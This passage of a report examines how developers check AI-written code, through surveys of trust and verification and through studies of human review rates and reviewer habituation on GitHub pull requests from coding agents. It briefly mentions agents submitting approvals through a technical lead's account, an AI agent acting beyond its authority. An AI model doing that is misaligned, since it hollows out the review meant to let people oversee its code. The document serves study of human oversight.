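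None of these four surveys observed anyone checking. In the closest comparison from usage records, Anthropic found that users visibly checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, while 56% of employees say they usually or always verify accuracy. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second a share of workers, and the logs don't include checks made elsewhere, so the gap doesn't show that employees exaggerate. The experiment by Yu and colleagues compared people's stated preferences about using AI with their behaviour, but didn't study checking.

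A direct test would have to follow the same people and the same outputs. Researchers could record volunteers' screens for a week, then ask them how they had checked particular documents. The recordings would show whether a volunteer had opened the source, but not how carefully she read it, and people who know they are being recorded may check more than usual. Planting a few errors in the AI's drafts would also show how many of the reported checks catch a mistake.

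## What software developers say about checking AI-written code

Developers' trust in AI-written code and their plans to check it don't necessarily match how much they check. A developer may distrust the code and plan to read all of it, then skip half because a release is due that afternoon. Another may trust it completely but read every line because her team requires it. Survey answers about checking are reports of what developers remember doing.

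In a survey by the software company Sonar, 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). These figures come from @IT's Japanese news report on the survey, *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026).

### Trust in AI output

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow:

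- 48.0% trust it when they can easily verify it.
- 16.3% trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions.
- 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks.
- 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks.
- 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.
- 0.5% were unsure or don't use AI tools.

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% matches the sum of the four answers that express any trust, however limited. The 2025 survey asked how much developers trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI output. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted it and 33% trusted it. The 33% is slightly higher than the 31% Stack Overflow now gives. A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong, but accepts a function they can test in a minute, would probably have counted as distrustful in 2025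 and as trusting in 2026. The change in answer options may therefore explain much of the increase.

The respondents may also have changed, since the 2025 survey had 49,009 responses. People choose whether to take part, and Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). AI use affects who visits that website. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visit less for simple questions, while 16% said they visit more to check the sources of AI answers. The survey could therefore miss some heavy AI users and include too many people who check AI output.

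The most popular answer was that developers trust output "when I can easily verify" it. This comes closest to describing a check, but developers who can easily verify output may not do so. A developer might accept a short script because he could test it, without ever testing it.

Stack Overflow also discusses how AI users verify answers, and says 93% of respondents think "it all comes down to citing your sources". Those respondents called source citations at least somewhat important, so this figure also measures a belief.

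### Checking before a commit

Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers around the world who had used AI at work in the past year, and published the results in January 2026. It sells a platform for managing code quality, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked code.

The 96% who don't fully trust AI code include both people who expect a mistake in every function and people who expect one a year. Many of the developers who told Stack Overflow they trust AI for some tasks would probably also say they don't fully trust it, so the two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest.

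If the same developers answered both of Sonar's questions, between 48% and 52% didn't fully trust AI-written code and didn't always check it before committing. This is good evidence that distrust alone doesn't make developers check every time. It is weaker evidence that unchecked code reaches users, for two reasons.

The share of developers who say they "always" check AI-written code before committing it excludes anyone who skips even one check. The skipped checks may be mostly on prototypes, since developers in the survey used AI more often for prototypes (88%) than for mission-critical services (58%). The share also excludes developers who check code only after committing it. Programmers often commit unfinished work to their own copy of a project and test it later, before anyone merges it. @IT also reports that 95% of developers spend time reviewing or correcting AI code, so nearly everyone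 seems to check some of it.

In 2026, JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report, 58% spend more time reviewing AI-generated code and other output, and 42% spend more time correcting or rewriting it. They may not be reviewing it more closely, because they may also have far more code to read. If a developer's tools double the amount of code and she reviews for 50% longer, she spends 25% less time on each line.

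Less experienced developers also thought more highly of AI's work. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% rated AI's solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. The beginners may well be right, but they are probably less able to find mistakes in AI's code.

### How reviewers say they spend their time

Sonar asked developers about checking code before they commit it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied the next stage, the review of pull requests. They asked 239 people the same questions about pull requests written by humans and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Asking the same people about both makes the comparison more reliable, because a generally strict reviewer is strict in both sets of answers.

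The researchers collected 516 email addresses of people who had commented on code reviews in projects where AI agents were active, and 3,357 more from other established open-source projects. They also advertised the survey on LinkedIn. If they wrote to every address, no more than 7% of those people replied. The respondents were experienced, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, but they don't represent developers in general.

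About 65% of respondents said they start with less trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, 24% with the same trust, and 11% with more. Respondents then ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each, from 1 (most) to 8 (least). The table shows the average ranks for pull requests that were candidates for merging.

| Activity | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
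| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code and context | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Understanding the intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Running the code or trying it out | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |

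Running the code rose the most in the ranking. Understanding the intent fell the most, from first place to fourth, and writing feedback fell from sixth to last. Reasoning about difficult logic moved into first place, although its average did not change. All the other differences were statistically significant.

The ranks don't show whether reviewers spend more time on AI-written code. A reviewer who spends an hour on a colleague's pull request and ten minutes on an agent's could still rank running the code higher for the agent's. The eight ranks always add up to 36, so when some activities move up, others must move down. Feedback may have fallen only because testing rose, even if reviewers write as many comments as before.

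### What reviewers want before they approve

Reviewers also said what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. They were asked separately what they would do if part of a change was probably right but they couldn't verify it in time.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve:** I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
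| **Enough to approve:** tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| **Enough to approve:** the explanation I was given | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **If unsure:** block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| **If unsure:** ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| **If unsure:** approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The change for explanations could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. Half of the respondents chose the same basis for approval in both cases. When asked directly, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests, 28% said about the same and 11% said less.

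To verify difficult logic, 65% of reviewers said they run or inspect tests for AI code, compared with 52% for human code, but fewer accepted tests as enough to approve AI code than human code. Rahman and colleagues argue that these answers are consistent, because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without settling whether it is right. For instance, an agent that misunderstands a discount rule may write a test that repeats the misunderstanding, so the faulty code passes.

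Reviewers were almost twice as likely to say they rely on their own reasoning when approving AI code as when approving human code, but fewer said they mentally simulate difficult logic in AI code (46%) than in human code (56%). These two answers are harder to reconcile. Reviewers may reason from what they see when they run the code, or one answer may describe the standard they would like to meet and the other their usual methods.

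Reviewers also wanted to know who is responsible for the code. For AI-written pull requests, 29% said unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing, compared with 15% for human-written ones. When asked what they would most like to receive at the start, 36% wanted a summary of which parts AI generated and which a person edited. A third wanted the submitter to state that they can explain and maintain the change, which doesn't show that the code works but does give reviewers someone who can answer questions and fix problems.

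The question about unverified code measures what developers intend to do, which may differ from what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Labelling the change as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, while more complex code made them more likely to accept incorrect changes. The developers judged single changes without knowing the author's track record or having to consider who would maintain the code, so the experiment doesn't refute the survey. But it suggests that reviewers may overstate how much stricter they are with AI code.

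### Which contributions reviewers look at

Before checking a pull request, a reviewer has to decide whether it is worth the time. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report on this decision, also from a survey of 239 reviewers in 31 countries. They found that reviewers don't reject code simply because AI wrote it. Reviewers said they were willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if:

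- it makes a limited change;
- it gives reasons that fit the project;
- someone has tested it beyond the project's automatic checks;
- the person who submitted it answers questions;
- someone will take responsibility for the code after the merge.

When these were missing, reviewers were more likely to postpone the pull request, pass it to someone else, audit it, or reject it. With newcomers, reviewers cared more about how the person took part in the current review than about their profile's reputation.

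The researchers distinguish between whether a change is correct and whether it can be reviewed. An agent's fix to a payment system may be correct, but if it changes thirty files without explanation, the reviewer has to work out what it was meant to do. An unfinished fix that clearly explains what is still uncertain may be easier to review. So whether a contribution gets a careful check depends partly on how much work the submitter has already done.

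### Checks that leave no comment

Code repositories usually don't record whether a reviewer ran the code on their own computer, read neighbouring files or rewrote part of the logic to see if the result was the same. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 20.5% of respondents said they rewrite some logic when verifying AI code, compared with 11.1% for human-written code.

Reviewers ranked running code and reading its context higher for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones, and they ranked writing feedback last. If they do what they say, AI-written code could receive fewer comments than human code even when they check it just as carefully. Similarly, a maintainer deciding what to review may read an agent's description, see that nobody has tested the change, and leave the pull request open without commenting. The repository would show no review, although she had looked at the pull request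 and had a reason to stop.

The survey may also miss some of the people whose habits are hardest to see in repositories. Its invitation list included 516 reviewers from projects with active agents, chosen because they had posted at least one review comment. This left out reviewers who never comment, whether they read everything or approve changes without reading them.

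## How often AI-written code is reviewed in public repositories

Estimates of the share of agents' pull requests that people review range from about one in six to almost nine in ten. Much of the difference comes from which projects and months researchers study and what they count as a review. In projects where both people and agents contribute, the two kinds of pull request are about equally likely to have a recorded human review. But agents' pull requests are much more likely to be reviewed only by the developer who set the agent to work.

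### How researchers find AI-written code

Code rarely shows who wrote it, so researchers search GitHub for traces that agents leave. Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts, such as copilot-swe-agent. Others use a developer's account but may add a label, work on a branch (a separate copy of the code) whose name starts with "codex/", or add a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" to the commit message. *Agentic Much?* (2026) lists 196 rules for detecting 63 agents from such traces.

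No single kind of trace identifies all AI-written code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 28,909 projects by searching for the settings file of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The file doesn't show which code the agent wrote, and searching for it alone would have missed 32,941 pull requests. Searches also produce false matches. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for "claude" anywhere in the details of a commit's authors, which could also match a human programmer named Claude.

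Much of the research on reviews uses *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories. *AIDev* identifies them by account, label and commit data. Most studies of reviews use a smaller part of the dataset, which has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). OpenAI's Codex produced 65% of these pull requests and Claude Code only 1%. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), so the results mostly describe how people handled Codex's pull requests more than a year ago.

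AIDev is also not a random sample of GitHub. As *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out, a repository enters the dataset only if someone has used a recognised agent there. The dataset leaves out the suggestions that GitHub Copilot offers while a programmer types.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found traces of AI in 17% of the pull requests that people and agents submitted to leading AI projects in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers treat this as a minimum because the command-line version of Codex adds no marker by default, and a "squash merge", which combines several commits into one, can erase the markers that other tools add. Branch names are uneven evidence of AI use. In a sample of branches, the researchers found further proof of an agent's work on 95% of those starting with "codex/" but only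 42% of those starting with "claude/". They couldn't tell who had written the rest.

Pull requests with no trace of AI use are usually counted as human. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* removed 1,044 of the 6,618 pull requests (16%) in AIDev's human comparison sample because bots or AI agents had made them. Hidden AI code tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose reviewers check 80% of human pull requests and 70% of AI pull requests, and AI wrote 34 of every 100 pull requests but left traces in only 17. The "human" group would then have a review rate of 78%, and the measured gap would be 8 percentage points instead of 10.

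### What counts as a review

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) added 174,567 human pull requests to the AIDev dataset, drawn from the same repositories and months. This study and three others use different definitions of a human review.

| Study | Pull requests | What counts as a human review | Does the developer who ran the agent count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | Merged or not | A review comment by a person | Apparently yes |
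| Gao and colleagues | Closed, merged or not | A comment or review by a person who didn't open the pull request | Only if the agent opened it from its own account |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged | A person taking part in the review | Yes, but they also report these cases separately |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged within eight weeks | A formal review by a person other than the author | Only if the agent opened it from its own account |

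These choices can change the result a great deal even when the data are the same. The first two studies use AIDev's smaller collection. In the first, 15.9% of agents' pull requests had a human review, while Gao and colleagues' counts imply that 44% had human feedback. Their figure is probably higher mainly because they include ordinary comments in the conversation, though they also leave out pull requests that are still open. They may also have mistaken some automated accounts for people, since their tool identifies bots by how they comment and can fail when an account has commented little.

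*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts human comments as review even when they don't evaluate anything, such as "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me). The researchers tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but found that the two overlapped too much. The paper does not count approving a change without a comment as review.

### The results from AIDev

The table shows that study's results as shares of all pull requests in each group. The last two columns cover only repositories with pull requests in both the agent and human samples.

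| Recorded review | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **Any human review** | **15.9%** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The 61.4% covers pull requests that neither humans nor AI tools reviewed. AI tools were the only reviewers of another 22.7%, so 84.1% had no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a later study of how often agents' code needs fixing, incorrectly cites 61.4% as the share without human review.

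*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 agent pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Many of the unmerged requests that only AI had reviewed were abandoned. Some of the 22.7% may therefore be proposals that no person ever took up, and those put no unread code into the project.

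In the shared repositories, the rates of human review for agents' code and people's code differ by less than one percentage point. Agents' code appears to get about half as much human review when the first column is compared with the last because the agents' overall figure includes the other repositories. In those, people reviewed 10% of the agents' 23,980 pull requests, and 74% had no recorded review.

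Some of those other repositories may belong to a single developer who has nobody to ask for a review, but we can't assume that they all do. AIDev contains only a sample of human pull requests, so the comparison can leave out a repository that people contribute to. Busy projects are more likely to have a human pull request in the sample, so the shared repositories are probably busier than the others and may have stricter rules about review.

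The comparison within the shared repositories also has a weakness, because it pools all their pull requests. A project that reviews nothing might contribute a hundred pull requests by agents and only one by a person, so equal overall review rates don't prove that each project treats the two kinds equally. The researchers also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Human comments on agents' and people's pull requests differ more in content than in frequency. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 2% on people's pull requests. A developer might give such an instruction after reading every line of the code, or after only seeing that a test failed. Since an instruction counts as human participation, the 30.1% may include pull requests that nobody evaluated.

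### The rise in reviews since mid-2025

Agarwal and colleagues sampled public projects that had both agent and human pull requests between May and November 2025. They retrieved the full histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026, which included more than 2.5 million pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

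The AIDev results end in July 2025, so they miss nearly all of this change. They also include proposals that nobody merged, so the two studies conflict less than the gap between 84% and 12% suggests.

The researchers interpret the data as an early willingness to merge agents' work unchecked, followed by a shift to normal practice. The share of projects that merged *every* agent pull request without review fell from 34% to 13%, which fits this interpretation, but it could also have fallen because projects merged more agent pull requests, making it less likely that all of them went unreviewed. The fall in the overall rate doesn't have this problem, though a few large projects could strongly influence it.

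More reviews also don't necessarily mean more careful reviews. In the 12% figure, a pull request counts as reviewed even if the only person who commented was the developer who ran the agent. Another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers became less thorough over time.

The same data can also give very different answers depending on how researchers average them. For people's pull requests, the share merged without human review was about 14% across all pull requests, 30.5% for the average project and near zero for the median project. Three invented projects show how this can happen:

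| Project | Merged pull requests | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Large project | 800 | 0% |
| Medium project | 100 | 0% |
| One-person project | 100 | 100% |

Across the three projects, 10% of all pull requests have no review. When the share of unreviewed pull requests is calculated separately for each project, the average is 33% and the median is zero. The 10% figure describes the code that enters public projects, while the average and median describe how projects behave.

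### Counting the developer who ran the agent

For the average project over the whole period, Agarwal and colleagues divided merged pull requests by who had taken part in the review.

| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
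| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The second row shows self-review, which is more common for agents' pull requests than for humans'. A comparison within the same 1,553 projects confirmed this, so the difference doesn't arise merely because agents are popular in one-person projects.

Agents' pull requests had an independent review more often than people's (65.5% compared with 48.0%) if we treat the agent as the author and the developer who ran it as a separate reviewer. If we treat the agent as a tool and the developer as the author, the agents' share drops to 25.4%.

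Both ways of counting are defensible, but the first makes an uneven comparison. Someone who writes a function by hand normally knows what is in it, so a human pull request with no review has still had one person's attention. An agent's pull request has had the same attention only after one developer has read it. If we count the people who know the code, 25.4% of agents' pull requests have at least two on record, compared with 48.0% of people's. This probably favours the agents, because it assumes that the developer who ran the agent looked at the code in all of the 25.4%.

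Self-review can still catch mistakes. The developer knows what she asked for and may notice that the agent has built a monthly report instead of a weekly one. She is less likely to notice a mistake in her own request. If she forgot to mention that some customers pay in euros, the code may do what she asked and still send out wrong invoices.

Gao and colleagues found that feedback on merged pull requests varied with the account that opened them. Among those that developers opened from their own accounts with an agent's help, 79.0% had no feedback from another person, compared with 1.7% of those that an agent opened from its own account. The share was 19.8% for pull requests without detected AI use.

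If a developer asks an agent for a fix and comments on the result, her comment counts as outside feedback when Copilot's bot opened the pull request, but not when she used Codex and opened it herself. The two groups also contain different agents, which people may use for different tasks. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that people ignore code from a colleague's agent and study code from a bot.

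Gao and colleagues looked at contributors who had written none of a project's existing code. Projects merged their AI-assisted pull requests in 0.18 days on average, or a little over four hours, and 87% of the merged ones had no feedback from anyone else. Some of these contributors could be core developers who joined later or changed accounts, because the researchers measured ownership just before a project's first AI-assisted pull request and didn't link different usernames that belong to one person. The result is therefore only weak evidence that maintainers accept strangers' AI code with little review. As an explanation for the result, the researchers suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks.

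### Reviews in leading AI projects

The most recent figures come from Bodkin and colleagues, who studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, when their methods found no traces of AI in the code. The repositories merged about 54,000 pull requests from the first quarter of 2024 and 162,000 from the second quarter of 2026. The researchers present these figures as a sign that outside auditors should test whether AI developers understand their own code.

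The researchers separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter and called them "fleet operators". They defined the group by volume alone and draw no conclusion about its use of AI, although the name suggests developers who run fleets of agents. One of these accounts could belong to a maintainer whose script submits routine version updates.

| Share with a human review | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
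|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77% | 79% |
| Trace of AI | – | 71% |
| Fleet operators | 49% | 20% |
| All merged pull requests | 76% | 68% |

In the nine months from October 2025, the median monthly gap in review rates between pull requests with and without a trace of AI was 8.1 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.4 points in December to 17.9 in February, so a study of a single month could have reported almost no difference or a large one.

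The gap disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. Weighted this way, both rates were 78% in June 2026. The gap is therefore concentrated in repositories that merge a lot of AI code per regular contributor. To see how the weighting matters, suppose one project has two regular contributors and merges 900 AI-written pull requests, of which people review 60%, while another has twenty and merges 100, of which people review 80%. People review 62% of all these pull requests, but the rate weighted by contributors is 78%. The rate weighted by pull requests is the right one for estimating the risk that a given piece of AI code was merged without review, while the rate weighted by contributors is closer to what a typical contributor sees.

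Fleet operators account for the whole fall in overall review coverage. If we leave them out and add up the researchers' monthly counts, people reviewed 77% of pull requests both in early 2024 and in June 2026. Meanwhile, fleet operators' share of merged pull requests rose from 5% to 15%, and people reviewed fewer of their pull requests.

Part of that last change comes from the growing number of projects in the study. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% of fleet operators' pull requests in June 2026, compared with 20% across all repositories. That is still well below the rate for everyone else, but close to the 49% of early 2024. The very low recent figures may therefore be due more to newly included repositories than to changed habits in established ones.

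Reviewers are also writing fewer comments per line of changed code. In early 2024, they wrote about 4.0 per thousand changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, this had fallen to 1.8 in pull requests with no trace of AI and 1.4 in those with one. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a possible sign of declining attention.

But the average reviewed pull request with no trace of AI also grew, from about 370 changed lines to 600, by the researchers' totals. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.1, which is also the figure for AI-written pull requests. Comments per line therefore fell mostly because pull requests got longer. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read anyway, so comments per line may have fallen less for the code that matters.

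### Whether anyone looked at code with no recorded review

People do examine code without commenting on it. In Bodkin and colleagues' data, people reviewed about 77% of the pull requests that didn't come from fleet operators, but only 20% to 26% had a human comment on a specific line, so at least two-thirds of the reviewed pull requests had no such comment. A GitHub review can be a plain approval, and a study that counts only comments as reviews would classify many approved pull requests as unreviewed.

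A developer may also read and run an agent's code before she opens the pull request, then merge it a minute later. GitHub's public record would show the change as unreviewed even if she had spent an hour checking it.

The differences between kinds of code also suggest that people choose what to leave unreviewed. Agarwal and colleagues found no human review on 69% of agents' pull requests that added tests, 41% of those that reorganised existing code and 25% of those that fixed bugs. For people's pull requests, the share ranged only from 8% to 14%. Reviewers seem to save their attention for changes that could do more damage. Someone has to look at a pull request, at least briefly, to see that it only adds tests, unless the project merges such changes automatically.

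Merge times, however, suggest that at least some of the earlier agent pull requests were merged with little or no checking. In May 2025, the median merged agent pull request went in about 20 minutes after it was opened, compared with roughly 5 hours for people's. Twenty minutes is enough to read a small fix but not a change to thirty files. By early 2026, the median for agents had risen to between two and three hours, over the same months in which recorded reviews became more common. If developers had simply begun to record checks they were already making, we wouldn't expect merging to take so much longer, although larger changes or busier maintainers could also explain the slowdown.

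A recorded review may be empty too, like the approvals that agents submitted through the technical lead's account at the London startup Manji described.

The share of agent pull requests in AIDev that nobody looked at therefore can't be much higher than the 84.1% without a recorded human review, and it could be far lower. Even a much better count of comments and approvals wouldn't establish the true share, because GitHub's public data don't show whether anyone opened the changed files. A company would need its own records to find out.

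## How closely reviewers look at AI-written code

Over the first seven months of 2025, developers who reviewed many pull requests from AI agents approved a growing share of them and wrote fewer comments. The reviewers may have become careless, the code may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which code needed a close look. Public records can't show which of these happened.

### Signs of a close review

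Researchers infer review depth from a few signs, and each of them can mislead.

| Sign | Why researchers use it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines | People usually have to read a line to comment on it | A careful reader may have nothing to say about good code |
| Requests for changes | The reviewer found something to object to | Some reviewers put objections in ordinary comments or fix the code themselves |
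| Approval without a comment | The reviewer may not have read the code | She may have run it and found no fault |
| Time from opening to review | Nobody can read a large change in a minute | A pull request may wait all day and then get two minutes' attention |

Comment counts also depend on whose comments researchers include. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running language models. Over the projects' history, the average number of comments per merged pull request rose from 0.87 to 3.63 in vLLM and from 0.74 to 2.81 in SGLang. These figures leave out inline comments and include comments by bots, which could produce the same rise even if human reviewers wrote less than before.

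*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did, and interprets this as a sign that reviewers engage with them more actively. However, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in the AIDev data. Only about 18% of the review comments were from people discussing the code itself rather than giving instructions to AI tools.

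### Approval rates rise with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people change as they review more agents' code. It covers the 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. They wrote 11,429 reviews in about seven months, with a median of 17 per person. The study compares the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

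| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of inline comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The 14.5-point figure is larger because it measures the same gradual rise from end to end. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for 20%.

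Reviews also came later, with the median time from opening a pull request to its review rising from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second.

In the same repositories, the share of reviews that approved people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. For agents' pull requests, it rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The researchers conclude that the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers who have seen many sound changes from agents stop looking hard for faults, especially when they have a lot to review.

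### Whether reviewers became less careful

The argument for habituation has four steps:

1. As reviewers gain experience with agents, they approve more of the agents' work.
2. They also write fewer comments.
3. The agents' pull requests haven't become easier to review.
4. Reviewers must therefore be looking less closely.

The data support the first step, but the approval rate is the share of reviews that are approvals, and one pull request can have several reviews. If a reviewer comments on a pull request twice and then approves it, one of her three reviews is an approval, a rate of 33%. If she comments on a later pull request only once before approving it, the rate is 50%, although she approved both. She may have commented less because she read less closely or because the agent's first draft was better.

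The fall in comments may partly result from the rise in approvals, which makes it weaker evidence that reviewers are putting in less effort. Suppose approvals average 0.3 inline comments, other reviews average 1.3, and neither average changes. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews would then reduce the overall average from 1.02 to 0.88, a fall of 14%, even if reviewers read every change as carefully as before. The researchers found that people whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while people whose rate stayed about the same didn't comment less. They see this as a sign of declining effort, but the same pattern could appear if approvals simply need fewer comments.

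The third step is the weakest. The researchers' evidence is a median number of changed lines that stayed about the same, but size is a poor measure of difficulty. Ten lines that change how a shop calculates tax can be harder to check than 500 lines of documentation. Even if the changes were just as difficult, they may have contained fewer mistakes. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly.

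There is some evidence that better agents did not cause the rise in approvals. In a model of each person's approvals that included both the date and the number of earlier reviews, the number of reviews mattered and the date hardly did. If the agents' updates had caused the rise, the date should have mattered more. However, a person's reviews accumulate over time, so the two effects are hard to separate with about 17 reviews per person.

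Experience could also lead to better code, because many reviewers of agents' pull requests are the developers who gave the agent the task. After twenty attempts, such a developer may write clearer instructions and know which tasks the agent does badly. The rise in approvals was clearest for Copilot, at 9.1 points, while the change for Devin, Codex and Cursor was small enough that it could be due to chance. Copilot can open pull requests from its own account, so the developer who requested the code can appear in the data as its reviewer.

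Reviewers may also have learned which kinds of work the agents do well. Someone who has seen an agent correctly update forty software libraries can reasonably spend less time on the forty-first and more on its changes to the login page. The researchers argue that people whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, though they accept that some of the reduction may be rational. That test seems too strict, since a good reason to trust some code is also a good reason to spend less time on it. To tell learning from carelessness, we would need to know whether reviewers were missing more mistakes.

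The comparison with people's pull requests makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone. But it can't distinguish reviewers getting used to agents' code from agents writing better code. It also compares monthly totals, because only 26 people had reviewed enough in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually.

The longer waits are just as ambiguous. The researchers suggest that pull requests spent longer in a queue and then received less attention, but they measured only the total wait, which would also increase if reviewers were reading more carefully.

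Habituation is therefore plausible but unproven. Rahman and colleagues' respondents, by contrast, said they were more likely to block AI-written code than human-written code when they were unsure about it. Both could be true if experienced reviewers are unsure less often, whether or not their confidence is justified.

### The language of reviewers' comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 inline comments for a shift toward vaguer wording, such as "this seems off" instead of "rename the variable on line 42". Such a shift might suggest that reviewers had stopped paying attention. The paper used the same 400 people and 11,429 reviews as the earlier study, and two of the researchers worked on both. Its finding that approvals rose therefore confirms the earlier calculation but isn't independent evidence.

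They measured how varied the comments' vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments mentioned specific code, and whether comments asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures fell significantly as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the earliest tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the latest, so the drop in words per review came from reviewers commenting less often.

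This is evidence against reviewers' comments gradually becoming empty, but reviewers may still have been reading less. For example, a reviewer could skim nine pull requests, then study the tenth and leave a detailed comment on it.

The researchers did find a change when they used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Individual reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones more than two random halves of the same reviewer's comments differed from each other. But reviewers changed in different directions, and the differences could come from a change in what they were working on, such as a move from the payment system to the search page.

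A program trained on these numbers to tell early comments from late ones scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but always answering "late" would have scored 0.71. The trained program would therefore be a poor way to detect inattentive reviewers. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how often comments mentioned specific code, so a change in the comments would be unlikely to give early warning.

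### More reviews with less attention to each

In the project histories that Agarwal and colleagues collected, agents' merged pull requests became much more likely to have a human review after mid-2025. The habituation data end in July 2025, so the two findings mostly cover different months, but they would be compatible even if they covered the same ones.

Suppose a team has ten hours a week for reviews. At first it receives 20 pull requests and reviews ten of them, or 50%, spending an hour on each. Later it receives 50 and reviews 45 of them in the same ten hours. Coverage rises to 90%, but the average time per review falls to about 13 minutes.

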